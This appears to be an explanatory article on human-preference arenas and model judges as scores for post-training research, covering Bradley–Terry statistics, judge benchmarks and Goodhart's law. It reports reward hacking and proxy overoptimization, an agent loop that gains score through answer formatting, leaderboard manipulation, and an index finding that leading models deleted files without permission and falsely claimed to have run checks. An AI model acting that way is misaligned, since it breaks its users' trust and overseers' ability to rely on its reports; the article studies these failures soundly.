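# Human-preference arenas and model judges as targets for post-training research

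## Post-training and the problem of scoring open-ended answers

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is called a base model, and post-training is all the later training that shapes it into an assistant. Some of what post-training improves is easy to check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Much of the rest, such as whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful, has no answer key, so researchers rely on preferences instead. They collect votes from people who compare two anonymous models' answers on a public website, called an arena, or they ask another language model, called a model judge, to choose the better answer.

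Preference scores matter more now that AI agents have begun to run post-training experiments. An agent working alone must repeatedly judge whether its latest change improved the model, and for open-ended answers it has little except these scores to go by. Whether agents can do this research unaided depends a good deal on how much the scores cost and how reliable they are.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

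A base model given the line "Write a short toast for a colleague who is retiring" may well continue with a second writing exercise, because such lines often appear in lists of exercises in its training text. Although the model has seen many toasts, it has not learned to respond to a request by writing one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it.

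Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People or stronger models write good answers to sample requests, and the base model trains on them with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. The model quickly learns the form and style of these answers by imitating them, but the training signal doesn't indicate which of two acceptable answers is better.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the better answer in each pair. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. These labels are easier to collect than demonstrations, since many people who could not write a good toast can still recognise the better of two.

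In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences to predict which answers people will like. According to Lambert's online textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, this cycle often runs for thousands or millions of batches. For maths and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has lately drawn more attention than any other part of training.

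### The loop that an agent would automate

Researchers decide by trial which examples to train on, how many to use, how long to train and what reward to give, because theory does not settle these choices. They propose a change, train a model with it, score the result and keep the change only if the score went up.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) records an AI agent going through this loop. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had ten hours on one high-end graphics processor (GPU) to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B, a small base model, on HumanEval, a test of completing Python functions. It first scored the untouched base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then found a public set of coding examples, wrote a filter to drop any that contained function names from the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. That run hit a time limit after nearly six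 hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of 150 problems. With 48 minutes left, it trained on 30,000 examples with two passes over them, and submitted the resulting model, which scored 37.3%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62, and Rank and colleagues estimate that the GPU time for one such run costs up to about $30.

The last decision rested on a difference of 13 problems, between 43 and 56 correct out of 150. If we treat the two scorings as independent samples, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much by chance about one time in nine. Keeping the new version was still sensible, but a loop that makes hundreds of such decisions will keep a fair number of changes that had no effect.

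The loop keeps any change that raises the score, whatever the reason, and this is a more serious problem than noise. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the base models in *PostTrainBench* averaged 8.5%. Guessing would earn 25%, and the models fell below that largely because they failed to answer in the required format. When Rank and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat formatting, the same models reached 22.6% without any training. An agent that aims at the plain GPQA score can therefore gain about 14 points by teaching the model to answer in the required format, and the record will not distinguish this from a gain in scientific knowledge.

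### Loss, exact match and preference

Pretraining loss is the cheapest of the common scores. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

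If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69; at 0.1 it contributes 2.30. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^L$. Measuring loss takes one pass over text that the model has not seen, with no answers to generate or grade, and because the loss is averaged over many tokens, it can reveal very small differences. It doesn't measure whether the model can do anything with its predictions. A post-training researcher could compute the loss of a finished assistant, but that would show how well the assistant continues arbitrary text, which is no longer what it is meant to do.

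An exact-match test compares the model's final answer with a key. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition commonly used as a benchmark, suits this well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Once someone has written the problems, testing a new model takes only the computing time to produce its answers and a trivial program to mark them. Scores are noisy because there are few questions. The 2025 edition has 30, so a model that can solve 30% of such problems will have a standard error of about 8 points, and many real improvements are smaller than that. The test also gives full marks for a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, and it loses its meaning if the questions have leaked into the training data, which is why the agent above wrote its filter.

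A request for a retirement toast has no answer key. One model might write four warm sentences and another a page with three jokes and a closing quotation. A reader or a model judge picks one, and over many requests the picks add up to a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent, with ties counted as half. Arenas also fit a statistical model to votes on many different pairs of models. A human voter needs time to read two answers carefully, while a model judge takes seconds and far less money. Either way, each new version of the model needs new comparisons because its answers haven't been judged yet, whereas an answer key can be reused indefinitely.

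Each comparison also yields little information. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ independent comparisons, so distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes around 2,500 of them. Part of the variation is disagreement, since two attentive readers can prefer different toasts without either being wrong. A preference also reflects only what the reader noticed. If the page-long toast attributes its quotation to the wrong person and the reader doesn't check, the error doesn't count against it, and the reader may have chosen it for its length.

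In *PostTrainBench*, Rank and colleagues call post-training a well-defined stage because standard tests can measure its gains directly. That holds for five of their seven benchmarks. The other two, creative writing and health advice, have no exact answers, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges the responses. For writing, it compares each answer with one from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than those behind commercial assistants. The official assistant versions of the four base models average 70.2% on this measure, and the raw base models average 1.3%. The measure clearly separates assistants from base models, but it doesn't show whether the assistants' stories are good, only that GPT-5-mini tends to prefer them to a weak model's.

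### The quarrel over loss

Loss is objective and easy to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. He argues that most techniques in the field only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so developers should track progress in prediction. He also wants them to agree on limits to how low loss may go until they understand and can monitor their models better. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

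Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The drawback most relevant to post-training is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this gain largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also points to GPT-4.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had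 a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored only 137, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order.

It is harder to say how much progress perplexity misses in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with equal base-model perplexity, capability rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own curve as a sign that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data, and that different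 tokenizers and datasets make scores hard to compare between companies.

Pachocki had conceded much of this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that he names himself, including comparison across companies and advances outside pretraining. It adds that a developer can game the number. For example, a model could remain capable without using the letter Z, but if it gives Z zero probability, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. An auditor would catch that trick at once, though perhaps not a subtler one. According to 机器之心, Kaplan similarly says that a developer facing a limit could make its loss look worse by adjusting the last phase of training, and that this would not reduce sales because customers don't buy models for their loss.

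### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Loss tracks ability fairly well as long as nobody gains by moving it, and the same is true of any proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality one wants. A developer under a limit would try to raise loss, and a post-training researcher tries to raise a win rate. Both are working to change the number, which they can do without changing the quality.

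A little algebra shows how this happens without any intent to cheat. Write the proxy score of an answer as $P = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ the scorer's error. Suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed around zero. Among answers with score $p$, the average quality is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = p\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the error varies as much as the quality does, half of any apparent gain is error. That is disappointing but harmless, since a higher score still means a better answer on average.

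The harm begins when the assumptions fail. Training changes what the model writes, so if the scorer overrates some feature, such as a confident tone, training can increase that feature well beyond anything in the examples people used to check the scorer. The scoring error then grows as optimization continues, and quality can suffer, as when the model gives a confident answer where it should say "I don't know". Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls, which looks like steady progress to anyone tracking only the proxy.

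### Reward and yardstick

A preference score can serve as a reward or a yardstick in post-training, and how quickly it becomes unreliable depends on which. When it is a reward, the scorer rates every answer the model produces during training, and each rating shifts the weights slightly towards whatever scored well. Over the thousands or millions of batches that Lambert describes, the algorithm can exploit even a slight error in the scorer if the error is consistent. When the score is a yardstick, researchers use it only after training, to choose between candidate models. Each candidate gets one score, and no gradient from that score updates the weights.

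A flawed metric does less damage when used to evaluate models than when used as a training reward, but only if few candidates are compared. Picking the best of four models puts little optimization pressure on the metric. An agent that tries hundreds of changes overnight and keeps each one that raises the win rate is also optimizing against the metric, though more slowly and crudely than a training algorithm would.

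Using the same judge for training and for the final comparison makes the problem worse, because the comparison then rewards whatever the model learned to exploit in training. Researchers usually guard against this by evaluating with a different judge, or with human voters whose preferences were not used in training. This works to the extent that the training judge and the evaluator make different mistakes. If a model judge and human voters both overrate page-long toasts, a model that has learned to write long toasts will do well with both.

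## How an arena turns votes into scores

Arena, with a capital letter, is the website that popularized this way of comparing models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, and took its current name in 2026.

In Arena's battle mode, a visitor enters a request, such as one for a retirement toast, and sees answers from two unnamed models, according to the site's *How It Works*. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The classic interface has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't sway it. Visitors can also vote in chats with models whose names they know, but Arena leaves those votes out of its leaderboards.

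Some anonymous votes don't count either. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only a limited sample of votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. Another filter drops conversations where the user tries to make a model reveal its name, and a third drops users whose votes look arbitrary. If the vote on the toast passes these filters, it becomes one row in a very large regression.

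### From votes to strengths

Arena can't simply publish each model's win rate, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. It fits a Bradley–Terry model instead. This gives each model $i$ a single strength, $\theta_i$, and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two strengths:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

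The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of votes in which model $i$ beat model $j$, with a tie adding half a vote to each side. The procedure then maximizes the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for votes without ties. The formula amounts to a logistic regression, and Arena can add terms for other factors, including the length and formatting of the answers.

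With only two models the solution is easy to see. If one wins 580 of 1,000 votes, the likelihood is highest when the predicted win rate is also 58%, which requires a strength difference of $\ln(580/420) = 0.323$. Arena rescales this so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$S_i = c + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i \approx c + 173.7\,\theta_i$$

A 58% win rate therefore corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Arena's first-placed model had this win rate against its twentieth, so the top 20 models were within about 56 points of each other. The constant $c$ does not affect any prediction. Arena adds 1,000 to bring the scores into the range of chess ratings, and calls the rescaling purely cosmetic.

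Bradley–Terry scores can also be used to compare two models that no voter has compared directly. If A leads B by 56 points and B leads C by 56, A is predicted to beat C 66% of the time, even if no one has voted on that pair. Arena depends heavily on these indirect comparisons. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard and 9,241,799 votes. Those models form about 91,000 pairs, so the average pair has only about 100 votes. On their own, 100 votes would give a pair's win rate a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

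Votes are unevenly spread because new models have had little time to collect them and the site picks some pairings more often than others. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of comparison appears. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a likelihood in which each vote has weight $1/P$, where $P$ is the probability that the site picks that pair. The weighting makes a model's score depend less on which opponents it met most, but it also widens the margin of error, since a few votes on rare pairs carry a lot of weight.

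### How precise a score is

Take a model whose opponents are about as strong as it is and already have well-measured scores. Its win rate is then near 50%, with the familiar standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ votes. At that level, a change of one percentage point in the win rate corresponds to a change of 0.04 in strength. The standard error of the strength is therefore $2/\sqrt{n}$, and on Arena's scale

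$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This is about 6 points after 3,000 votes and 2 points after 27,000. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or $681/\sqrt{n}$. A late-2026 text leaderboard from Arena prints such an interval beside each score, and the simple formula comes close to it:

| Votes for the model | Published interval | $681/\sqrt{n}$ |
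|---|---|---|
| 4,273 | ±10 | 10.4 |
| 12,696 | ±6 | 6.0 |
| 20,779 | ±5 | 4.7 |
| 84,375 | ±3 | 2.3 |
| 132,181 | ±3 | 1.9 |

For models with very many votes, the published intervals are wider than the formula gives, because their opponents' scores are also uncertain, some votes compare them with much weaker models and so add little information, and the weighting adds variance. Arena computes the published intervals with a closed-form expression rather than by refitting the statistical model to resampled votes. Anyone can repeat the calculation on Arena's public datasets with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source leaderboard code.

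The top two models on that leaderboard scored 1526±10 and 1522±5. A 4-point gap means the leader should win 50.6% of their matchups. If we treat the two errors as independent, the margin of error on the gap is about ±11 points, and there is roughly a one in four chance that the second model is actually stronger. Each model would need about 58,000 votes before a 4-point gap exceeded the margin of error. By 22 November the gap at the top was 7 points, which still corresponds to a win rate of only 51%.

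Arena shows part of this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. The leader's range was first to third, and the twentieth-place model's was 11th to 32nd. Post-training researchers are usually interested in gaps of this size. A 52% win rate, which takes around 2,500 comparisons to distinguish from an even contest, corresponds to a 14-point gap. On this leaderboard, a model 14 points below sixth place was about a dozen places lower.

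### What the model assumes

These intervals account only for chance variation in votes. They are computed as if the Bradley–Terry model were correct, and that model makes some strong assumptions.

A model's overall score depends on what visitors ask for, since the same model may write excellent code and dull speeches. In Arena (2026), the two leading models were 7 points apart overall but only 1 point apart, at 1,549 and 1,548, on prompts about software and IT the same day. Arena publishes many such category leaderboards, which help readers who know what they want a model for, but each uses fewer votes and so has wider uncertainty intervals. A model may also change while keeping its name. Of the 129 models that Chen and colleagues found in Arena's log for 2023–24, 23 had names under which the developer or the site could later serve a different version.

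The votes must also represent the use the score is meant to describe. Arena's visitors choose to come, and they decide what to ask and how carefully to read. The site's design also affects which conversations produce votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and from May it counted the votes. These conversations have longer and harder prompts and involve more coding, so the mix of conversations behind the scores changed even though no model had changed.

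The new votes had two biases that Arena could measure. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression to correct for it. This works for a bias that someone has noticed and can code as a variable, but it doesn't correct for visitors who don't check facts, such as whether a toast attributes its quotation to the right person.

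The standard error also treats votes as independent, although many come from the same people. In Chen and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models. If those voters have unusual tastes, more of their votes will narrow the interval without bringing the score closer to what other people prefer.

### What happens when voters disagree

The assumption that voters share a taste has a consequence that is easy to miss. At the maximum of the likelihood, the number of wins that the fitted strengths predict for each model equals the number it actually had:

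$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes between the two models. If all pairs have met equally often, a model with more wins must have a higher strength. The ranking is then the order of the models' average win rates against all the others, and Arena's weighting pushes the fit towards this case.

Averaging win rates in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every candidate ranked below it. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, cite a proof of this equivalence by Siththaranjan and colleagues and point out that Bradley–Terry leaderboards should therefore have the known weaknesses of the Borda count. This matters when groups of voters want different things, but not when voters differ only by random error, because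 then the best model wins under any sensible rule.

Suppose that 60% of voters like brief answers and 40% like thorough ones. Model A is brief, B is thorough, and C is a weaker version of B. The first group ranks them A, B, C, and the second ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its votes against each of the other models. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. B therefore leads, although most voters prefer A. If C leaves the leaderboard, A moves into first place even though voters' preferences haven't changed.

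Fleisig and colleagues tested this dependence on third models with a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes. For each model, they looked for a second model whose presence would help the first one's ranking, added as many as ten copies of the second with the same record of wins and losses, and refitted the scores. One model rose from 19th place to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, so a ranking near the top can depend appreciably on which lower-ranked models are in the data.

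A second difficulty is that pairwise votes do not show how voters are divided. Haghtalab and colleagues construct two electorates choosing among six models, $a$ to $f$. In the first, 60% of people rank them from $a$ down to $f$, and 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different ranking, and everyone's favourite is $a$, $b$ or $c$. Each pair of models splits the vote the same way in both electorates, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is also the same, with $a$ first and $f$ last. Everyone in the second electorate will find their favourite among the top three, but 40% of people in the first will find only the three models they like least.

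The fit is also poor. In this example each model beats every model below it 60% of the time, however far apart they rank, and one strength per model cannot reproduce that pattern. With equal numbers of votes on all pairs, the fitted scores predict about 53% for $a$ against $b$ and 66% for $a$ against $f$. An analyst could spot this error, but could not tell from the vote totals which of the two electorates had cast the votes.

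Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that protects large minorities. For any cut-off $k$, no more than roughly $1/k$ of users should prefer some model outside the top $k$ to everything inside it. The ranking for the divided electorate violates this at $k=3$, because 40% prefer $f$ to all of the top three. Their experiments show that Bradley–Terry rankings can also violate it on Arena data. Their method does better, but the number of comparisons it needs from each user grows with $k$, and many Arena visitors vote only once or twice. A single Arena score averages over such disagreements, so a gain may come from a change to the model that pleases one group of voters more than it annoys another.

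### Whether voters become harder to please

Users often complain that an assistant has got worse. Chen and colleagues used Arena's public log from May 2023 to August 2024 to examine whether the users had changed instead. They kept 1,260,967 votes on pairs in which both models were fixed versions, either dated releases or models with published weights. Their main measure was the share of "both are bad" votes, which they tracked over time within each pair, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

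The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, from an overall average of 17.1%. In the 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. The choice between the two answers was much steadier: voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. The share choosing the stronger model had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes, covering a small set of early models.

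Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, which was still about 1.6 points a month after controls for language, topic and difficulty. On easy single-turn English prompts it was 1.3. The rise also held when the researchers looked only at models whose answers had stayed the same length, a rough check that nobody had changed how the site ran them. Individual voters became harsher, by 1.9 points a month among those seen over at least a month, and voters who arrived later were harsher on their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle did not make voters harsher, which suggests that standards shift slowly as people get used to better models.

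There is strong evidence that the voters changed, but the cause is unresolved. The log identifies voters by network address rather than by person, and it contains no text, so nobody could check that the prompts were equally hard. The models on Arena improved almost linearly over the period, so their effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew month by month. Chen and colleagues also can't distinguish a voter who demands more from one who reads more closely. Their data end in August 2024, so the current rate of change is unknown.

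The finding is a reason to use comparisons rather than absolute ratings in post-training. Labels of "acceptable" from 2023 and 2024 reflect different standards, so a researcher who pools them may conclude that an unchanged model has declined. Using fixed reference models can correct for this. Among 18 models with enough votes, the average monthly rise was 1.40 points, but it fell to 0.19 when Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend estimated from other models' pairs.

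Arena scores still depend partly on how often voters pick a winner, however. Chen and colleagues' ratings count both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total. Its win rate drops from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, though nobody's preference between the two models has changed. Leaving ties out of a leaderboard should reduce this effect. Arena offers such a leaderboard, on which the two leaders of late 2026 scored 1550±13 and 1547±7 with about a quarter fewer votes.

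### Arena in late 2026

The research project is now a sizeable business. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. Arena announced that it had raised $150 million in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office. Haghtalab and colleagues put its January 2026 value at $1.7 billion.

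When LMArena first set out its plans as a company, it had not fully worked out a business model, but it expected AI developers to want neutral evaluations. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) describes the paid evaluation service that followed, which gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Eight months after its launch, the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, so that rate is an extrapolation from recent demand.

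Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This is a conflict of interest, though not in itself evidence of biased scores. The open code lets outsiders check how scores are calculated from the votes Arena releases, but not earlier choices, such as which models get more battles and which votes the filters remove.

Arena now also uses measures other than votes. In June 2026 it opened Agent Arena, for models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Users may not be able to compare two long sessions at a glance, so Agent Arena also uses signals from the session itself, including whether the user downloads the resulting files, expresses disapproval or has to ask again. In July it introduced a leaderboard that accounts for the factual accuracy of answers as well as preference, which addresses errors such as a misattributed quotation more directly than collecting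 more votes would.

The Alignment Index, which followed in October, uses such sessions to measure how reliably agents behave. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions, looking for failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's AI division, were among the best. Newer generations generally did better than older ones, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

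Measures of behaviour need as much care as votes. Agent Arena's score for steerability, a model's response to correction, at first counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score and one that made none earned nothing. In September, Arena changed the definition to cover every turn it could assess. Its measure of recovery from command-line errors had a similar flaw, and in October Arena replaced it with a count of failures per command. Simple rules had also wrongly counted some harmless results, such as an empty search, as errors, so Arena now uses a language model to judge whether each command failed.

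## How a model judge produces a win rate

A researcher who has trained a new model has to wait for Arena's visitors to vote on it. A benchmark with a model judge has a fixed set of requests and doesn't need visitors to vote, so anyone can score a new model at any time.

### One comparison, step by step

Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark from the group behind Arena, contains 750 requests, each with a stored answer from a baseline model. For the 500 requests in its "hard" set, which cover coding and mathematics, the baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini. To test a new model, a researcher collects its answers to the same requests. A program then sends the judge one request at a time, with the two answers labelled A and B.

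The judge also receives a fixed set of instructions, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) reprints. They tell it to write its own answer to the request, compare A and B with that answer, and correct any mistakes it finds. It should then consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and creative where that matters. Its reply ends with one of five verdicts: a strong or slight preference for A, a tie, or a slight or strong preference for B. The program repeats the question with the answers swapped, because many judges favour the answer in one position.

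Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, codes each verdict from −2 to +2 and averages the two orders. If the judge slightly prefers the new model in one order and calls a tie in the other, the request scores +0.5. Arena-Hard's own method counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. Suppose that 500 requests yield 1,000 verdicts: 150 strong and 300 slight preferences for the new model, 150 ties, and 300 slight and 100 strong preferences for the baseline. Plain counting gives a win rate of 52.5%, but the weighted score is

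$$\frac{3\cdot 150 + 300 + 0.5\cdot 150}{3\cdot 150 + 300 + 150 + 300 + 3\cdot 100} = \frac{825}{1500} = 55\%$$

A published Arena-Hard score is therefore not quite the share of comparisons won.

AlpacaEval, an older benchmark, doesn't use a written verdict. Its judge answers with a single token that stands for one of the two models, and the program reads off the probability the judge gave to each token. If the new model's token had a probability of 0.7, the new model earns 0.7 of a win. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate as the average of these probabilities over all $N$ requests:

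$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the judge's probability that the new model's answer to request $x_i$ is the better one. AlpacaEval shows each pair once, in random order.

Some judges don't expose their token probabilities. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, an open-source framework for running these benchmarks, ask the judge to score both answers out of ten and convert the difference into a probability:

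$$\Pr(B \text{ is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,(s_B - s_A)}}$$

With scores of 8 and 6, the higher-scoring answer counts as 0.65 of a win. Under both methods, a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

Repeating the same test gives a slightly different score. Yorke kept all the answers fixed and ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times with identical instructions, at temperature zero, which should make its output as repeatable as possible. The candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between any two runs, an average of 21% of the requests switched between win, tie and loss. The total hardly moved because the changes nearly cancelled: in the first pair of runs, 56 went towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline. The score still varied enough to move GPT-4.1 mini between 7th and 11th place among 28 models. The changes matter more to a researcher who uses single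 verdicts as labels for preference optimization, since about a fifth of those labels would be different if the judge ran again.

### Pairs, scores and rubrics

Comparing two answers is the most sensitive format when both are good, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Benchmarks avoid this by comparing every model with one baseline. This works best when the baseline is about as strong as the models under test, because a model that already wins 98% of its comparisons can raise its win rate by at most two percentage points.

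The judge can instead score a single answer, say from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer and suits a researcher tracking many versions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that such scores may miss small differences. For example, two toasts that both score 8 could still be easy to tell apart side by side. They also warn that the scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

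A rubric splits the judgement into yes-or-no criteria, each with a number of points. A rubric for the retirement toast might give 5 points for mentioning something the colleague actually did, give 3 for being short enough to say in a minute, and subtract 4 for inventing a fact. A toast that meets the first criterion, runs too long and invents a fact scores 1 out of a possible 8. Rubrics suit subjects such as medicine, where experts can write down in advance what a good answer must contain. They also show where a model lost points, but the score doesn't reflect anything the experts left out.

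In any of these formats, the prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps when the judge might otherwise miss an error. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to maths questions, some of which it could solve when asked separately. It accepted 14 of 20 as correct. It accepted 6 when it had to work out its own solution first, and 3 when the prompt included a previously generated solution. A judge might also miss the misattributed quotation in a toast, but nobody has written a reference for it.

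### The main instruments

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, with 80 two-turn questions they wrote by hand in eight categories. AlpacaEval appeared the same year, with 805 requests meant to represent what people had typed into a public demo. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built the first Arena-Hard automatically. They grouped 200,000 Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on qualities such as specificity and technical accuracy, and drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. This selection favours technical work and would probably have excluded a request for a toast. Arena-Hard 2.0 added a separate creative-writing set.

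| Instrument | Requests | Baseline | Usual judge | Judge's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | none needed | GPT-4 | score from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | probability of preference |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | five verdicts, both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative writing | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | five verdicts, both orders |
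| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | none | GPT-4.1 | criteria met or not met |

HealthBench, from OpenAI, is the best-known rubric test. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count 48,562 criteria in it, some of which subtract points when an answer meets them. The judge doesn't see how many points each criterion carries. A newer version uses real conversations between clinicians and models. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

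In 2026, developers mostly use Arena-Hard v2.0 and HealthBench, but with many different judges. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports Arena-Hard scores with GPT-4.1 as judge and without style control, so readers can compare them with other developers' figures. *SPARD* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge the creative-writing set and Claude 3.7 for a separate writing test of 32 prompts. *MeditronFO* (2026) grades HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, and finds it more lenient than GPT-4.1 on only some kinds of criteria, so no single correction makes the two sets of scores comparable.

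Even with the same judge, naming the benchmark isn't enough, because models can rank differently on different subsets of it. In the leaderboard that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces, GPT-4.5 scores higher than GPT-4.1 mini on Arena-Hard's creative writing subset (68.7 to 50.0) but lower on the hard subset (44.4 to 51.3). Scores also can't be reproduced once a company withdraws the judge. Lushtaku and colleagues give GPT-4o as an example and recommend open-weight judges partly for this reason.

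### How far judges agree with people

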